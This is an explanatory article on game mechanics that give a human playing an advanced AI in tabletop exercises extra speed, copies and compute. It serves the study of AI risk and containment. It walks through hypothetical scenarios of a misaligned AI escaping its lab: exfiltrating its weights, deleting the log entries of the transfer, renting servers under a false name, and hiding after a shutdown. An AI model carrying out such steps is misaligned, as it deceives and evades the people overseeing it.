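# Game mechanics for giving AI players superhuman speed, copies and resources

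## Why a human playing an advanced AI needs special rules

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play roles and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. Armed forces and cybersecurity teams use these games to rehearse crises. In recent years, researchers have also built them around advanced AI, to explore what governments and companies might do if machines surpassed human abilities. In some of these games, a person called the AI player takes the role of an AI system. That person thinks at human speed, follows one train of thought at a time and has only human ideas. Designers compensate with rules called advantage devices, which give the AI player something the other players lack to represent an advantage a machine would have.

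In 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described playing the AI in an exercise for about a dozen people. It was run by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and overtake humans by the end of 2027. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and with each round Adler's character grew more capable, including at training stronger AIs. A dice roll at the start had made it misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from the ones people wanted it to have. It would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though it was not evil. A human player needs no special talent to act on those values, but planning like a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence, is harder. Adler conceded that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could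 dream up".

Special rules matter because people play these games to learn something. If the person playing the AI misses an attack that a real system would have found, a flawed safeguard can look sound. Rules that make the AI too powerful also mislead players, because no safeguard looks worth having against an AI that always wins.

### How such a game runs

*Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out* (Goldman, 2025) lists the roles in Adler's game. The US government had several roles, including the President and the chief of staff. Other players represented the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its trailing rivals, the companies' safety teams, outside safety organisations, and the public and press. A surprise second AI player controlled a rogue AI in China's possession.

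The game runs in rounds, each representing a fixed period in the game's world. The facilitator, whom wargamers also call the umpire or game master, leads the game and describes the situation. The players talk and negotiate, then state their actions, meaning what their characters will attempt. The facilitator determines the outcome of each action and describes the new situation, which starts the next round.

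Wargamers use the term "adjudication" for deciding results. Kriegsspiel, the Prussian army's nineteenth-century map game, began with fixed rules for determining who had won a fight. A later form, "free" Kriegsspiel, left the result to an experienced umpire's judgement. The free form inspired a new wargame at the US Army War College, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. The AI Futures exercise also relied mostly on judgement, and its facilitator used dice only occasionally, when nobody could say what would happen. The drawback is that results depend on one person's quick rulings. One AI Futures player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's 2026 proposal, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies but felt that the game master's limited time made these difficult to provide.

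The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the standard format as eight to fourteen people playing for four hours, though Adler's session took five and the commenter remembered more than six. The project has run the exercise over 30 times. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and runs its own version. The AI player's character therefore starts out superhuman at one important job and, since most runs end with superintelligence, usually finishes superhuman at nearly everything.

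The facilitator can only rule on an action that someone has thought of. If a real AI system would have found a way out of a locked-down data centre but the human playing it can't think of one, there is no attempt to rule on. Generous rulings help with the plans the player has, but they can't make up for plans nobody thought of unless the rules let the player name a result without a method.

Some games avoid the difficulty by having no AI player. In *Intelligence Rising*, the role-playing game that Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) examine, players act for states and AI companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which ten to sixteen participants meet for two hours as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first of two turns, they face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learn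 that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The exercise's writers could declare that the agents had got that far without inventing the plan they followed. But an AI that exists only in the briefing papers cannot respond to the players' moves, so an AI player is worth the trouble when the question is how an AI would respond to what people do.

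*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* argues that a game would be boring and unrealistic if humanity and the AI were evenly matched from the first turn, because people who fear misaligned AI largely fear that it will overtake them before they notice. The designer instead has the AI players start almost as spectators and gain powers as stronger models appear. This design leaves open what those powers should be and how large.

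### What a designer can count

"Smarter than a human" is too vague to design game mechanics around, so it helps to split the advantage into parts. An AI might think faster than a person, or run as many copies at once, each a running instance of a model. It might have more resources, chiefly compute, the computing power that limits how many copies run and how fast. It might also have information that others lack, or think of better plans, which is a quality advantage.

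Speed, copies and quality correspond to three kinds of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Three entries in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki give his definitions with page numbers: Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* and Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Resources and information fall outside this scheme because they are things a mind uses rather than kinds of mind, and even an unintelligent player can have plenty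 of both.

Speed is the easiest of the five to put a number on. In a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, Bostrom imagines an emulation, a brain's workings copied in software, that runs a million times faster than the original and gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Anyone can check the sum: a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours. At ten thousand times human speed, he adds, a dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. (A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which makes an hour and a quarter, so he was being generous.)

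If a round of Adler's game stands for three months, an AI running at the same ten thousand times human speed has 2,500 years of thinking time in it, and one running at only ten times has two and a half years. Adler had half an hour, as did the people playing the President and the press. Because the game compresses the three months equally for every player, the AI has no speed advantage unless a special rule gives it one.

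Copies can also be counted, but the count is a weaker guide to what they can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Copies help when the work splits into parts, but they lose some of the gain to keeping each other informed. A designer who gives the AI player a thousand copies still has to decide how much they help with persuading a senator, for example, compared with searching software for flaws.

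Resources can be counted in chips or dollars, but information is only partly countable. A designer can list what each player sees and how many rounds late they learn it, and can change either by rule, but a secret's value depends on what its holder thinks of doing with it.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor, especially since a system can improve in several different ways. Bostrom compares differences in quality to the gap between humans and other animals, which suggests why extra time is no substitute. A dog with ten thousand times as long to think would still not follow a contract negotiation. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he had already written that the qualitative advantages of machines are harder to predict than their speed and may matter more. This is a problem for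 a game designer, because an advantage that is hard to quantify could decide the outcome.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) went further, objecting that speed is hard to relate to any advance in a program's intelligence because enough parallel hardware can always raise it. Recognising patterns, he argued, depends on a large memory with good indexing and retrieval. If he is right, giving the AI player more time represents less of a gain in intelligence than it seems to. In partial reply, Bostrom grants that the three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks, but he thinks each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A fast mind could use centuries of extra thinking time to design a better one. This reply works for real machines but not for the game, because an extra ten minutes gives a human player a somewhat better plan without making that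 player more intelligent.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of another exercise based on *AI 2027*, in Washington, shows what happens when a game has no rule for quality. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players shut it down across the world by unplugging the servers. That took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone, through hacking, social engineering or "something we'd never even think of". They may well have been right, but nobody found its winning plan during play, so the result rests on what the people in the room already believed about superintelligence.

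### The Army War College's attempt

The US Army War College faced the same difficulty with a military AI in 2019. It gathered two dozen officers and civilian experts for a two-day conference on how to imitate one in a wargame. The reporter Sydney Freedberg took part and described the conference in Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain*. A week before the conference, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the college how hard it is to convince senior officers of the value of something as untested and intangible as AI. The organisers hoped a game would convince them and persuade Army leaders to pay for something larger. They wanted ways to mimic an AI's effects that the college's own designers could turn into a computer simulation or a tabletop exercise within ten months, without new money.

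They had a famous precedent in the US Navy's wargames. Liptak, in *The [AI]nformation battlespace*, a second participant's account, reports that the Navy played 136 wargames before it entered the Second World War, most of them against Japan, and that the players gave naval aircraft more speed, range and payload than any aircraft of the time had. The method worked because these advantages are quantities, so a designer can write a longer range into the rules and see what the players do with it. Freedberg asked how to do the same for one side getting smarter, when the crucial advantage of an AI is that it can think of strategies no human could.

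He set out two general answers. The first is to have today's limited AI systems play a simplified game, and to treat how they handle its limited complexity as a stand-in for how a future AI would handle the real world. The second is to give human players an advantage that helps them out-think their opponents, such as more time, more people or better information.

The first answer has become much easier to try. In 2019 it meant adapting existing game-playing programs. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) draws on a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary in a hypothetical Arctic crisis, to test whether such a system could behave credibly as a state. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pairing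 and one for each model against a copy of itself. The Army War College now uses language models to build scenarios for its own wargame. In the Arctic and nuclear games, though, the models stood in for governments that humans run. A current model in the AI player's seat would play at real machine speed and reason differently from a person, but it would still plan like a current model, and the scenario may call for one several generations ahead. Freedberg suggested writing the software so that designers can plug in better AIs as they appear, which would reduce that gap but not eliminate it.

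The second answer needs no technology, and most of the conference's ideas were of this kind. Liptak reports a broad consensus among the working groups that the biggest asset AI could bring to a battlefield is speed and the processing of information. A game's rules can give a player both. The participants also discussed chess and Go programs that make moves no human player ever made, but they had fewer ideas for reproducing that ability. Adding people to the AI's side would widen the range of strategies, but only to others that humans could devise.

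The college also did not find out how well the ideas work. Andrew Hill, who led the workshop, left for the private sector, and Liptak thought it unlikely that anyone would complete the project. The conference's list is therefore a set of proposals by informed people, with no record of play. Designers of AI exercises have since come up with many of the same devices, several of which represent more than one of an AI's advantages.

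| Advantage | What a designer can count | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How many times faster than a person | Extra actions in a round; a longer clock; opponents whose orders take effect late |
| Copies | How many run at once | Parallel actions; several people playing one AI |
| Resources | Compute, money, equipment | A budget to spend each round |
| Information | Who sees what, and how late | Private information; a fuller or fresher view of the game; listening in on opponents |
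| Quality of thought | Nothing directly | Dice that decide whether the AI manages what it attempts; successes the facilitator grants without asking for a method; several people pooling ideas; a real AI in the seat |

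## Speed: extra actions, longer clocks and delayed opponents

An AI can be faster than a person at planning, acting or reacting to others, and a game has to represent these separately. An AI that plans quickly could settle the layout of a new data centre in an afternoon, but builders would still need many months to put up the walls. An AI that reacts in milliseconds could cut an intruder's connection before a human guard had read the alert, even if its long-term plans were poor. A rule for the wrong kind of speed gives the AI player an advantage that the AI in the scenario wouldn't have.

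### More time to think

The most literal speed device is a chess clock. In the Army War College's version, which Breaking Defense describes, the facilitator times both sides' moves and gives one side more time each turn. This simulates only faster thinking. The player has longer to choose an action but still takes just one, and it takes effect at the usual time.

A longer clock can give the AI player only a small speed advantage. If the human players have five minutes to decide and the AI player has thirty, the AI thinks six times as fast. A ratio of fifty would require giving the AI player over four hours per round, which is longer than the AI Futures Project's standard exercise takes in total. The facilitator can raise the ratio somewhat by giving the AI player the scenario early. Ten hours of preparation against half an hour at the table is a ratio of twenty, but it mostly improves the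 AI's opening, because the AI player can't prepare for moves that the other players haven't thought of yet.

Cutting the humans' time produces the same ratio and takes up less of the schedule, but it represents humans with less time to think rather than a faster AI. A real president with three months to consider a problem has advisers, briefings and time to sleep on it, and would still have them if the AI were faster. A ninety-second limit makes sense for an attack that unfolds in an hour, but in a three-month round it makes the President worse at the job for no reason in the scenario.

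### More actions in a round

A game can let the AI player take several actions in a round while everyone else takes one. This imitates faster execution, but it can make the AI player think less well because each action gets less planning time. In a half-hour round, an AI player with three actions has ten minutes to plan each, while the person playing the President has thirty minutes to plan one. Extra actions therefore work better when the AI player also has more time or colleagues to share the planning.

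It is difficult to decide how many extra actions to give. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person usually can't do 50 times as much, because most actions include waits that faster thinking does not shorten: a supplier has to deliver the chips, a senator has to call back, a culture has to grow in a laboratory. If the AI did get 50 actions in a game with ten other players taking one each, it would also account for 50 of every 60 rulings the facilitator has to make.

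Amdahl's law gives a better estimate. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Call the share of the job's time that speeds up *p*, and the factor by which it speeds up *k*. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) for the unchanged part plus *p*/*k* for the faster part. The number of jobs that fit into the old time is therefore

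1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a round represents 100 days and a human team needs the whole round for one action. The team spends 60 days thinking, writing and analysing, and 40 days waiting for other people and physical processes, so *p* is 0.6. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast does the 60 days of work in 1.2 days but still waits 40 days. Each action takes it 41.2 days, so about 2.4 actions fit into a round. In play, the AI gets two actions every round and a third action in two rounds out of five.

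| Share of the work that speeds up (*p*) | Thinks 10 times as fast | 50 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 actions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |

Unless nearly all the work is thinking, an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human finishes only slightly sooner than one that thinks 50 times as fast. Changing *p*, the share of the work that is thinking, from 0.6 to 0.9 makes a much bigger difference. The value of *p* depends on the task. It is high for searching software for flaws, which is almost all thinking, and low for getting a treaty signed, which is almost all waiting.

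A designer could therefore replace the fixed number of actions with a budget of days for the AI player. For example, a search for software flaws and a negotiation might each take humans 60 days. At 50 times human speed, the AI would use about two days of its budget on the search if it is 99% thinking, and 54 days on the negotiation if it is only 10% thinking. For each action, the facilitator has to estimate how long people would need and how much of that time is waiting, and the players can dispute both estimates.

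The formula assumes that the AI finishes one job before it starts the next, which is reasonable when each step depends on the result of the last or when every step needs the same senator. But an AI with unrelated projects could start a second while it waited on the first. In the example, each project needs 1.2 days of thought, so the AI could launch 50 of them in the first 60 days, and the last would finish on day 100. The naive answer of 50 is therefore right if the projects are independent and never compete for the same people or equipment while the AI waits. Most plans that matter in these games have a speedup between 2.4 and 50, and much closer to 2.4 if they are chains of dependent steps.

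The share *p* can also change during play. If human review of the AI's work took up 20 of the 40 days of waiting, a company that dropped the reviews would cut each action to 21.2 days and get 4.7 actions per round, almost twice as many. This gives the human players a choice between speed and oversight that a fixed allowance of extra actions would hide.

### What happened at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at the lab, although AI was automating some components of the research with humans still involved.

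By then AI was producing over 75% of the lab's production code, according to figures from the report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the same figures, the share of code changes with roughly three-quarters AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

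The value of *p* should reflect the share of time that AI speeds up, rather than the share of output it produces. A designer who set *p* at 0.75 because AI writes 75% of the lab's code would get 3.8 actions per round at 50 times human speed, but the lab itself saw no significant speed-up. If writing code took up a fifth of the time in a research project, an AI that wrote it instantly would make the project at most 1.25 times as fast, and less if engineers had to keep steering it. The work also piles up at the next stage. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI is speeding up the production of code and leaving human review as the bottleneck.

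Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more positive account in an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and had improved its competitive position. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) attributes his remarks to the Financial Times. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

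The two accounts are compatible. AI can do much of the work of improving a model without shortening the whole project, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after several releases that came too late for the October report. For setting a game's numbers, though, a finding about the overall rate of progress is more useful than an executive's phrase "major factor", which could mean almost any multiple.

Even the October finding covers one lab and the AI systems of 2026, while many exercises involve more capable ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the extent and effects of this automation remained uncertain. Most existing data were scores on capability tests, which may not reflect how much real work AI takes over. The paper's proposed metrics would instead track the automation and its effects on progress and oversight. Until more data of that kind exist,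 any value of *p* for a future AI is a guess. A designer can at least run the scenario twice, with *p* at 0.3 and then at 0.9, to see whether an AI with about one and a half actions fares differently from one with eight or nine.

### Moves in a row

The effect of extra actions depends on whether other players can act between them. If the AI player gets three actions, a game in which it takes all three before anyone else moves is very different from one in which the human players can respond after each.

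Suppose the AI wants to escape from the company that runs it. It copies its weights to an outside server, deletes the log entries that record the transfer, and rents more servers under a false name. If the security team gets a turn after the first action, it can read the log and have the outside server shut down. If the AI takes all three actions in a row, the entries are gone before the team can read them.

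Chess variants with double moves show how much an extra move is worth. In Monster chess, White has only a king and four pawns against Black's full sixteen pieces, but White makes two moves every turn. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, Black starts with 39 points and White with 4, not counting the kings. White still has a real chance of winning. The white king can capture a defended piece with its first move and step out of danger with its second, so defending a piece doesn't reliably protect it. If a white pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes a queen, White usually checkmates within a few moves.

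The endgames favour the double mover even more. A king and queen easily beat a lone king in ordinary chess, but in Monster chess Black can lose with them, and generally needs a second queen to be sure of winning. It is less clear which side the full starting position favours, and some players change the balance by giving White eight pawns or only two.

In Marseillais chess, which a Marseille newspaper published in 1925, both players move twice per turn. Neither has a lasting speed advantage, but White benefits from making the first double move, so a balanced version limits White's opening turn to one move. A player who gives check with the first move of a turn loses the second, so the opponent always gets to respond to an attack on the king. A facilitator could borrow this rule by letting the AI player act repeatedly until an action sets off an alarm, and then giving the humans a turn.

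The number of actions the AI takes in a row should depend on how long people need to respond. If each step of a network attack takes the AI an hour and the security team needs a day to react, the AI can complete about 24 steps before the first human response. But in the earlier example with 2.4 actions per round, each action took 41 days, so a government that noticed the first could easily respond before the second was complete. If the AI took both in a row, no one else could act for nearly six weeks. The AI player should therefore get long runs of actions in a cyberattack and ordinary turns in a slow project, even within one game.

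### Orders that arrive late

A designer can delay the orders of the AI's opponents instead of giving the AI more actions. Breaking Defense describes a battle game in which the AI-enabled side moves its pieces at once, while the other side waits a turn or two for its pieces to carry out their orders. The delay represents the staff work of turning a commander's plan into detailed timetables, including which road each unit takes, what artillery supports it and where it meets its fuel convoys. Computers are good at this kind of work, so the rule models an AI that shortens the time between choosing a plan and acting on it.

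One variant slows the opposing team's communication. Everyone on the AI's team sits in one room and talks freely. On the other team, the division commander and each brigade commander sit in separate rooms, all messages go through the umpire, and orders to a brigade arrive a turn late. The facilitator can also delay what the slower side sees, an information mechanic that lengthens the lag further.

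When the human players' orders are delayed, one order still takes effect every turn after the initial wait, but each responds to a situation that has since changed. Suppose a rogue AI is running on servers in one country, and in round one the humans order a raid that will take effect in round three. In round two the AI moves to another country, so the police find nothing. The same delay would hardly affect players who are building a chip factory, because their plan doesn't depend on where the AI is. The delay therefore hinders players most when they are trying to catch or contain the AI, which may be what the designer of a containment game wants to test.

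The War College proposed the delay for battles, so it needs rescaling for games with longer rounds. If each round represents three months, a president's order to disconnect a data centre takes six months under a two-round delay, although technicians on site could do it in an hour. Some actions, such as passing a law, do take that long, but an AI that needed a law passed would also have to wait for the legislature. It makes more sense to set delays by type of action than by side, or to switch to rounds of a day or an hour once the humans and the AI are in open conflict.

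### Responses fixed in advance

When events are too fast for the human players to take a turn, each of them can write a few standing instructions before the AI player moves, such as "if anyone copies the model's weights out of the building, cut the network connection". The AI player acts without seeing these instructions. The facilitator applies every instruction whose condition the action meets, and nobody can change an instruction until the next round. This imitates faster reaction, because the AI player can respond to what it finds during its move, while the humans have only the responses they planned.

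The device resembles how people already handle fast machines. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices fall too far, under rules written in advance. But the device needs a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise the best instruction is always to shut everything down at the first sign of trouble, and the players never face the dilemma that makes such rules hard to write in real life. The facilitator could include a few harmless events that look like attacks and make the players deal with the consequences of any shutdowns these events trigger.

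*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020), an exploratory report on crises between countries with autonomous weapons, describes a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which players made a related choice. They could put their military systems on different autonomy settings, and they used the settings to signal resolve and commitment to the other side. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. A setting is looser than a written instruction because it fixes how much freedom the machine has but leaves its exact response open. With both, people make the important decision before they know what they will be responding to.

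The escalation happened in a single wargame, so it shows a danger but not how common it would be. It suggests that designers should let advance commitments backfire. The report also found that machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. Instruction cards have the same weakness, because a card that requires a counterattack whenever a drone crosses the border still requires one when the other side has just telephoned to apologise.

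*AI as Strategist*, an analysis by researchers who put strategic scenarios to several AI models, describes a future in which AI agents would trade dozens of moves a day, probing for advantage, and human decision-makers might become "helpless observers". The researchers call their evidence anecdotal because it comes from a relatively small number of queries. If AIs did act that fast, even two dozen moves a day would add up to more than 2,000 in a round covering three months, too many for a facilitator to rule on one at a time. Players could instead write instructions for their AIs, and the facilitator could describe how the whole exchange turned out. The game would then test how well people delegate, which may be a more realistic test than how well they respond move by move.

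### Slowing down AIs that play games

The makers of game-playing AIs have had the opposite problem. Their programs really were fast, and they wanted to find out whether the programs also had good judgement. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar played professionals at StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each side commands an army, and OpenAI Five played them at Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a review for the UK Ministry of Defence, estimates that a player makes more than 100,000 decisions in a game of either. A program can win such a game with a mediocre plan if it gives orders quickly and precisely enough.

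OpenAI therefore raised its program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to a person's, before a public match in August 2018. It reported no sign that the change affected play, and attributed the program's strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. A game designer would like to have a similar comparison for every device, showing how much of the advantage remains when the speed is removed.

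AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute when it beat two professionals in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019. Professionals average around 300, according to *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), but many players still thought the contest unfair. A person's count includes a lot of redundant clicking, while AlphaStar wasted very few actions and could issue short bursts of perfectly aimed commands that no person could match. DeepMind then limited how many actions the program could take in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. Dario Wünsch, one of the two beaten professionals, advised on the new limits and said the later version felt fair. That version still reached Grandmaster level, so its success did not depend on the bursts, although its control of its units remained very precise.

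The same loophole exists in a tabletop exercise. If the AI player gets three actions per round and may save them, it can save nine over three rounds and then take them all in a row before its opponents can respond. A designer who wants to limit speed has to cap the number of actions the player can take in a row as well as the average per round.

Chua and colleagues also studied how players react when they learn that their opponent is superhuman. They ran simulated players through StarCraft II scenarios and had 32 people play against a professional-level AI whose action rate varied, telling only some of them about its abilities. Experienced players who knew tended to conclude that the AI was unbeatable, so they gave up on winning and pursued lesser goals, such as prolonging the game. Much of this evidence comes from the simulated players, so it is a weak guide to how officials would behave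 in a crisis exercise. But a facilitator who announces that the AI has eight actions to everyone else's one could well get the same reaction. It may help to tell players what each of the AI's actions depends on, such as a delivery or a signature, because someone could still stop the action at those points.

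## Copies and computing power

However fast an AI thinks, each copy of it works on one thing at a time. Compute limits how many copies can run, so a designer can begin with a budget:

number of copies = available compute / compute per copy

A lab that sets aside 400,000 chips for its AI and needs two chips per copy can run 200,000 copies. If its engineers shrink the model until a copy needs half a chip, the same chips can run 800,000. The AI player can therefore gain copies without anyone buying more chips, which matters in a game where governments try to slow AI by restricting chip sales.

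How much compute an AI player can use is harder to settle, because an AI inside a lab doesn't own the chips it runs on. Nearly all its copies are busy with work the lab assigned. If they could divert 1% of their time without anyone noticing, an AI player with 200,000 copies would have the equivalent of 2,000 for private plans, and the human players could reduce that number by monitoring more closely. An escaped AI can use all the compute it has, but it will usually have much less than a lab does.

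### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) calculated both extremes for 1,000 of the specialised chips a leading lab might have in 2027.

The number of copies and their speed depend on how fast a chip can read its memory. An AI writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chip has to read the whole 5-terabyte model, plus about 25 gigabytes of working memory for every copy it serves. A chip that serves 440 copies therefore reads 16 terabytes to produce one token for each. At 720 terabytes a second it can do this 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. At the other extreme, the lab spreads each running model over ten chips and has it serve only ten copies. The 1,000 chips then run only 1,000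 copies, but each produces 1,350 tokens per second. Dean equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts the slow copies at three or four times human speed and the fast ones at around a hundred times.

On these figures, running copies faster reduces their total output. The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many of them, so together they produce about 7% as much. Even near the slow end, halving the number of copies makes each one only about one and a half times as fast. A game that lets the AI player swap copies for speed at an even rate therefore overstates how much fast copies can produce.

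A designer could let the AI player choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones at the start of each round. Many copies suit a search through millions of files. Fast ones suit a plan in which each step depends on the last, although Amdahl's law still limits the gain from speed. In April 2025, Dean forecast that a leading lab would choose a middle option in early 2027, running about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. The estimates of how a lab would use its compute are best guesses that assume the scenario's rapid progress, so a designer should trust the trade-off more than the numbers.

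### Pieces, factions and points

An AI player can have several pieces on the table, each representing a group of copies with its own action. One group might be inside the lab and another on rented servers in a neutral country. The human players have to find each group and shut it down separately, so pieces suit games about an escape or a hunt. Like extra actions, they give the facilitator more rulings to make.

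Capturing an AI player's piece does less damage than capturing a soldier, because the AI can restart from any surviving copy of its weights if it has chips to run on. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies take a stolen model out of a data centre in about 25 fragments, and the active part of the theft lasts under two hours. Finding somewhere to run hundreds of thousands of copies would take much longer. The facilitator should therefore record whether the AI's weights are at each location and how much compute the AI can use there.

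When one player controls every copy of an AI, the copies in effect communicate perfectly. Even if one group of copies is on a network with no outside connection, the player still knows everything the other groups have learned. The facilitator can fix this by collecting written orders for that group before the connection breaks and holding the player to them.

Identical copies can help the humans too. The safety team in *AI 2027* gives its model a task, wipes its memory and repeats the task with a different framing, then treats any difference between the answers as suspicious. This fails against a single AI player, who remembers the first answer. It could work if two people played copies of the AI and the human team questioned them in separate rooms.

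Giving each copy its own piece becomes impractical once there are millions of copies with different owners. A designer can instead group the copies into factions and set each faction's strength by its share of the world's compute. In one AI Futures game, described in a player's account and the discussion that followed it, AIs with different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) came into conflict. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same prompt, so they counted as one faction. According to another participant, that faction began with 20% of the world's AIs and at one point had slightly more than 50%. If the game had divided ten AI actions a round among the factions in proportion to their size, this faction would have gone from two actions to five.

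The system prompt mattered as much as computing power in this game. The AIs put principles such as human rights first and obedience to their system prompt second. During a power struggle at a US lab, control of the physical computers and the prompt became important. A faction could change sides without gaining or losing any compute.

One commenter objected that the game had narrowed the AIs to between one and four groups. The commenter expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, because most of an AI's goals would come from its instructions. The participant replied that the five largest factions held about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people, so one to four factions were a reasonable approximation, alongside many minor AIs that could cause trouble or "shout warnings from the sidelines". Another reply said that the public had access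 to the best models during part of the game, and that the public's AIs didn't change the outcome much but might have if AI development had paused.

The participant's answer is convincing for contests of scale, such as a research race, where a thousand small AIs sharing 1% of the compute won't catch the leader. It is less convincing for events that a single well-placed AI can cause. For example, a copy with access to a minister's email can leak a secret however small its share of the world's compute. A designer could keep the few large factions and have the facilitator introduce one incident per round caused by the minor AIs.

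Shares also don't show growth in total compute. If every faction's compute doubles, the shares stay the same, even though there are now twice as many AIs and the same number of people. A game about rivalry between AIs can ignore this, but one about AIs and humans needs to track total compute as well.

Points suit a single AI with little compute better. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page offers the rules of a role-playing game in which the players together portray one AI, and a starter scenario that begins in a stage called Confinement. The game gives the AI compute points to spend on "computational actions". The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool* page describes a companion tool in which players and the game master log the points as the AI spends them and track each action's progress from turn to turn. Templates fill in some details of the most common actions.

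Points are useful because they make the AI player choose between actions. With 12 points for a turn, for example, an AI might spend eight searching for a flaw in its network and four studying the staff who guard it, which leaves none for improving itself. The designer shapes the game by deciding how many points each action takes. If persuasion takes one point and hacking takes ten, the players will see an AI that escapes by persuading people, whether or not a real one would.

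*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* extends the idea to all the factions. Its author had tried The Endgame, a game with no resource limits, and proposed limiting actions by five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Running existing models would take a little compute every round, and training the newest ones would take a lot. An AI that wanted more copies would then need resources that other players own, which gives them a reason to bargain with it and a way to stop it.

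### Diminishing returns

Doubling the number of copies rarely doubles the result. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading lab runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. Together they do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. But the lab's algorithmic progress, meaning its discovery of better ways to build and train AI, becomes only four times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes the gap to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

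The factor of four applies only to algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of all AI scaling since 2020, according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If the other half comes from adding compute, and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, AI progress as a whole becomes about two and a half times as fast.

A curve through the scenario's figures helps with other numbers of copies. If the lab had 1,000 engineers beforehand, 1,500 times the labour produced four times the progress. The simplest curve that fits is

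progress = labour^0.19

where both are multiples of their starting levels. On this curve, ten times as many copies make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The 1,000 engineers are a guess, but starting from 300 or 3,000 only moves the answer between about 1.5 and 1.7. In a game, the AI player might need ten times the copies for each extra step on a research track.

The return is poor partly because AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for their own thinking. In Dean's forecast, the leading lab spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. Dean keeps the share for running researchers at 6% because a larger one would create many researchers with too little compute to test their ideas.

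A game can reproduce this by making a player divide one pool between copies and experiments, and setting progress equal to the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. A pool of 40 units split evenly gives a progress score of 20, while 36 units on copies and four on experiments gives 12. The rule is crude, but it stops the AI player from putting everything into copies.

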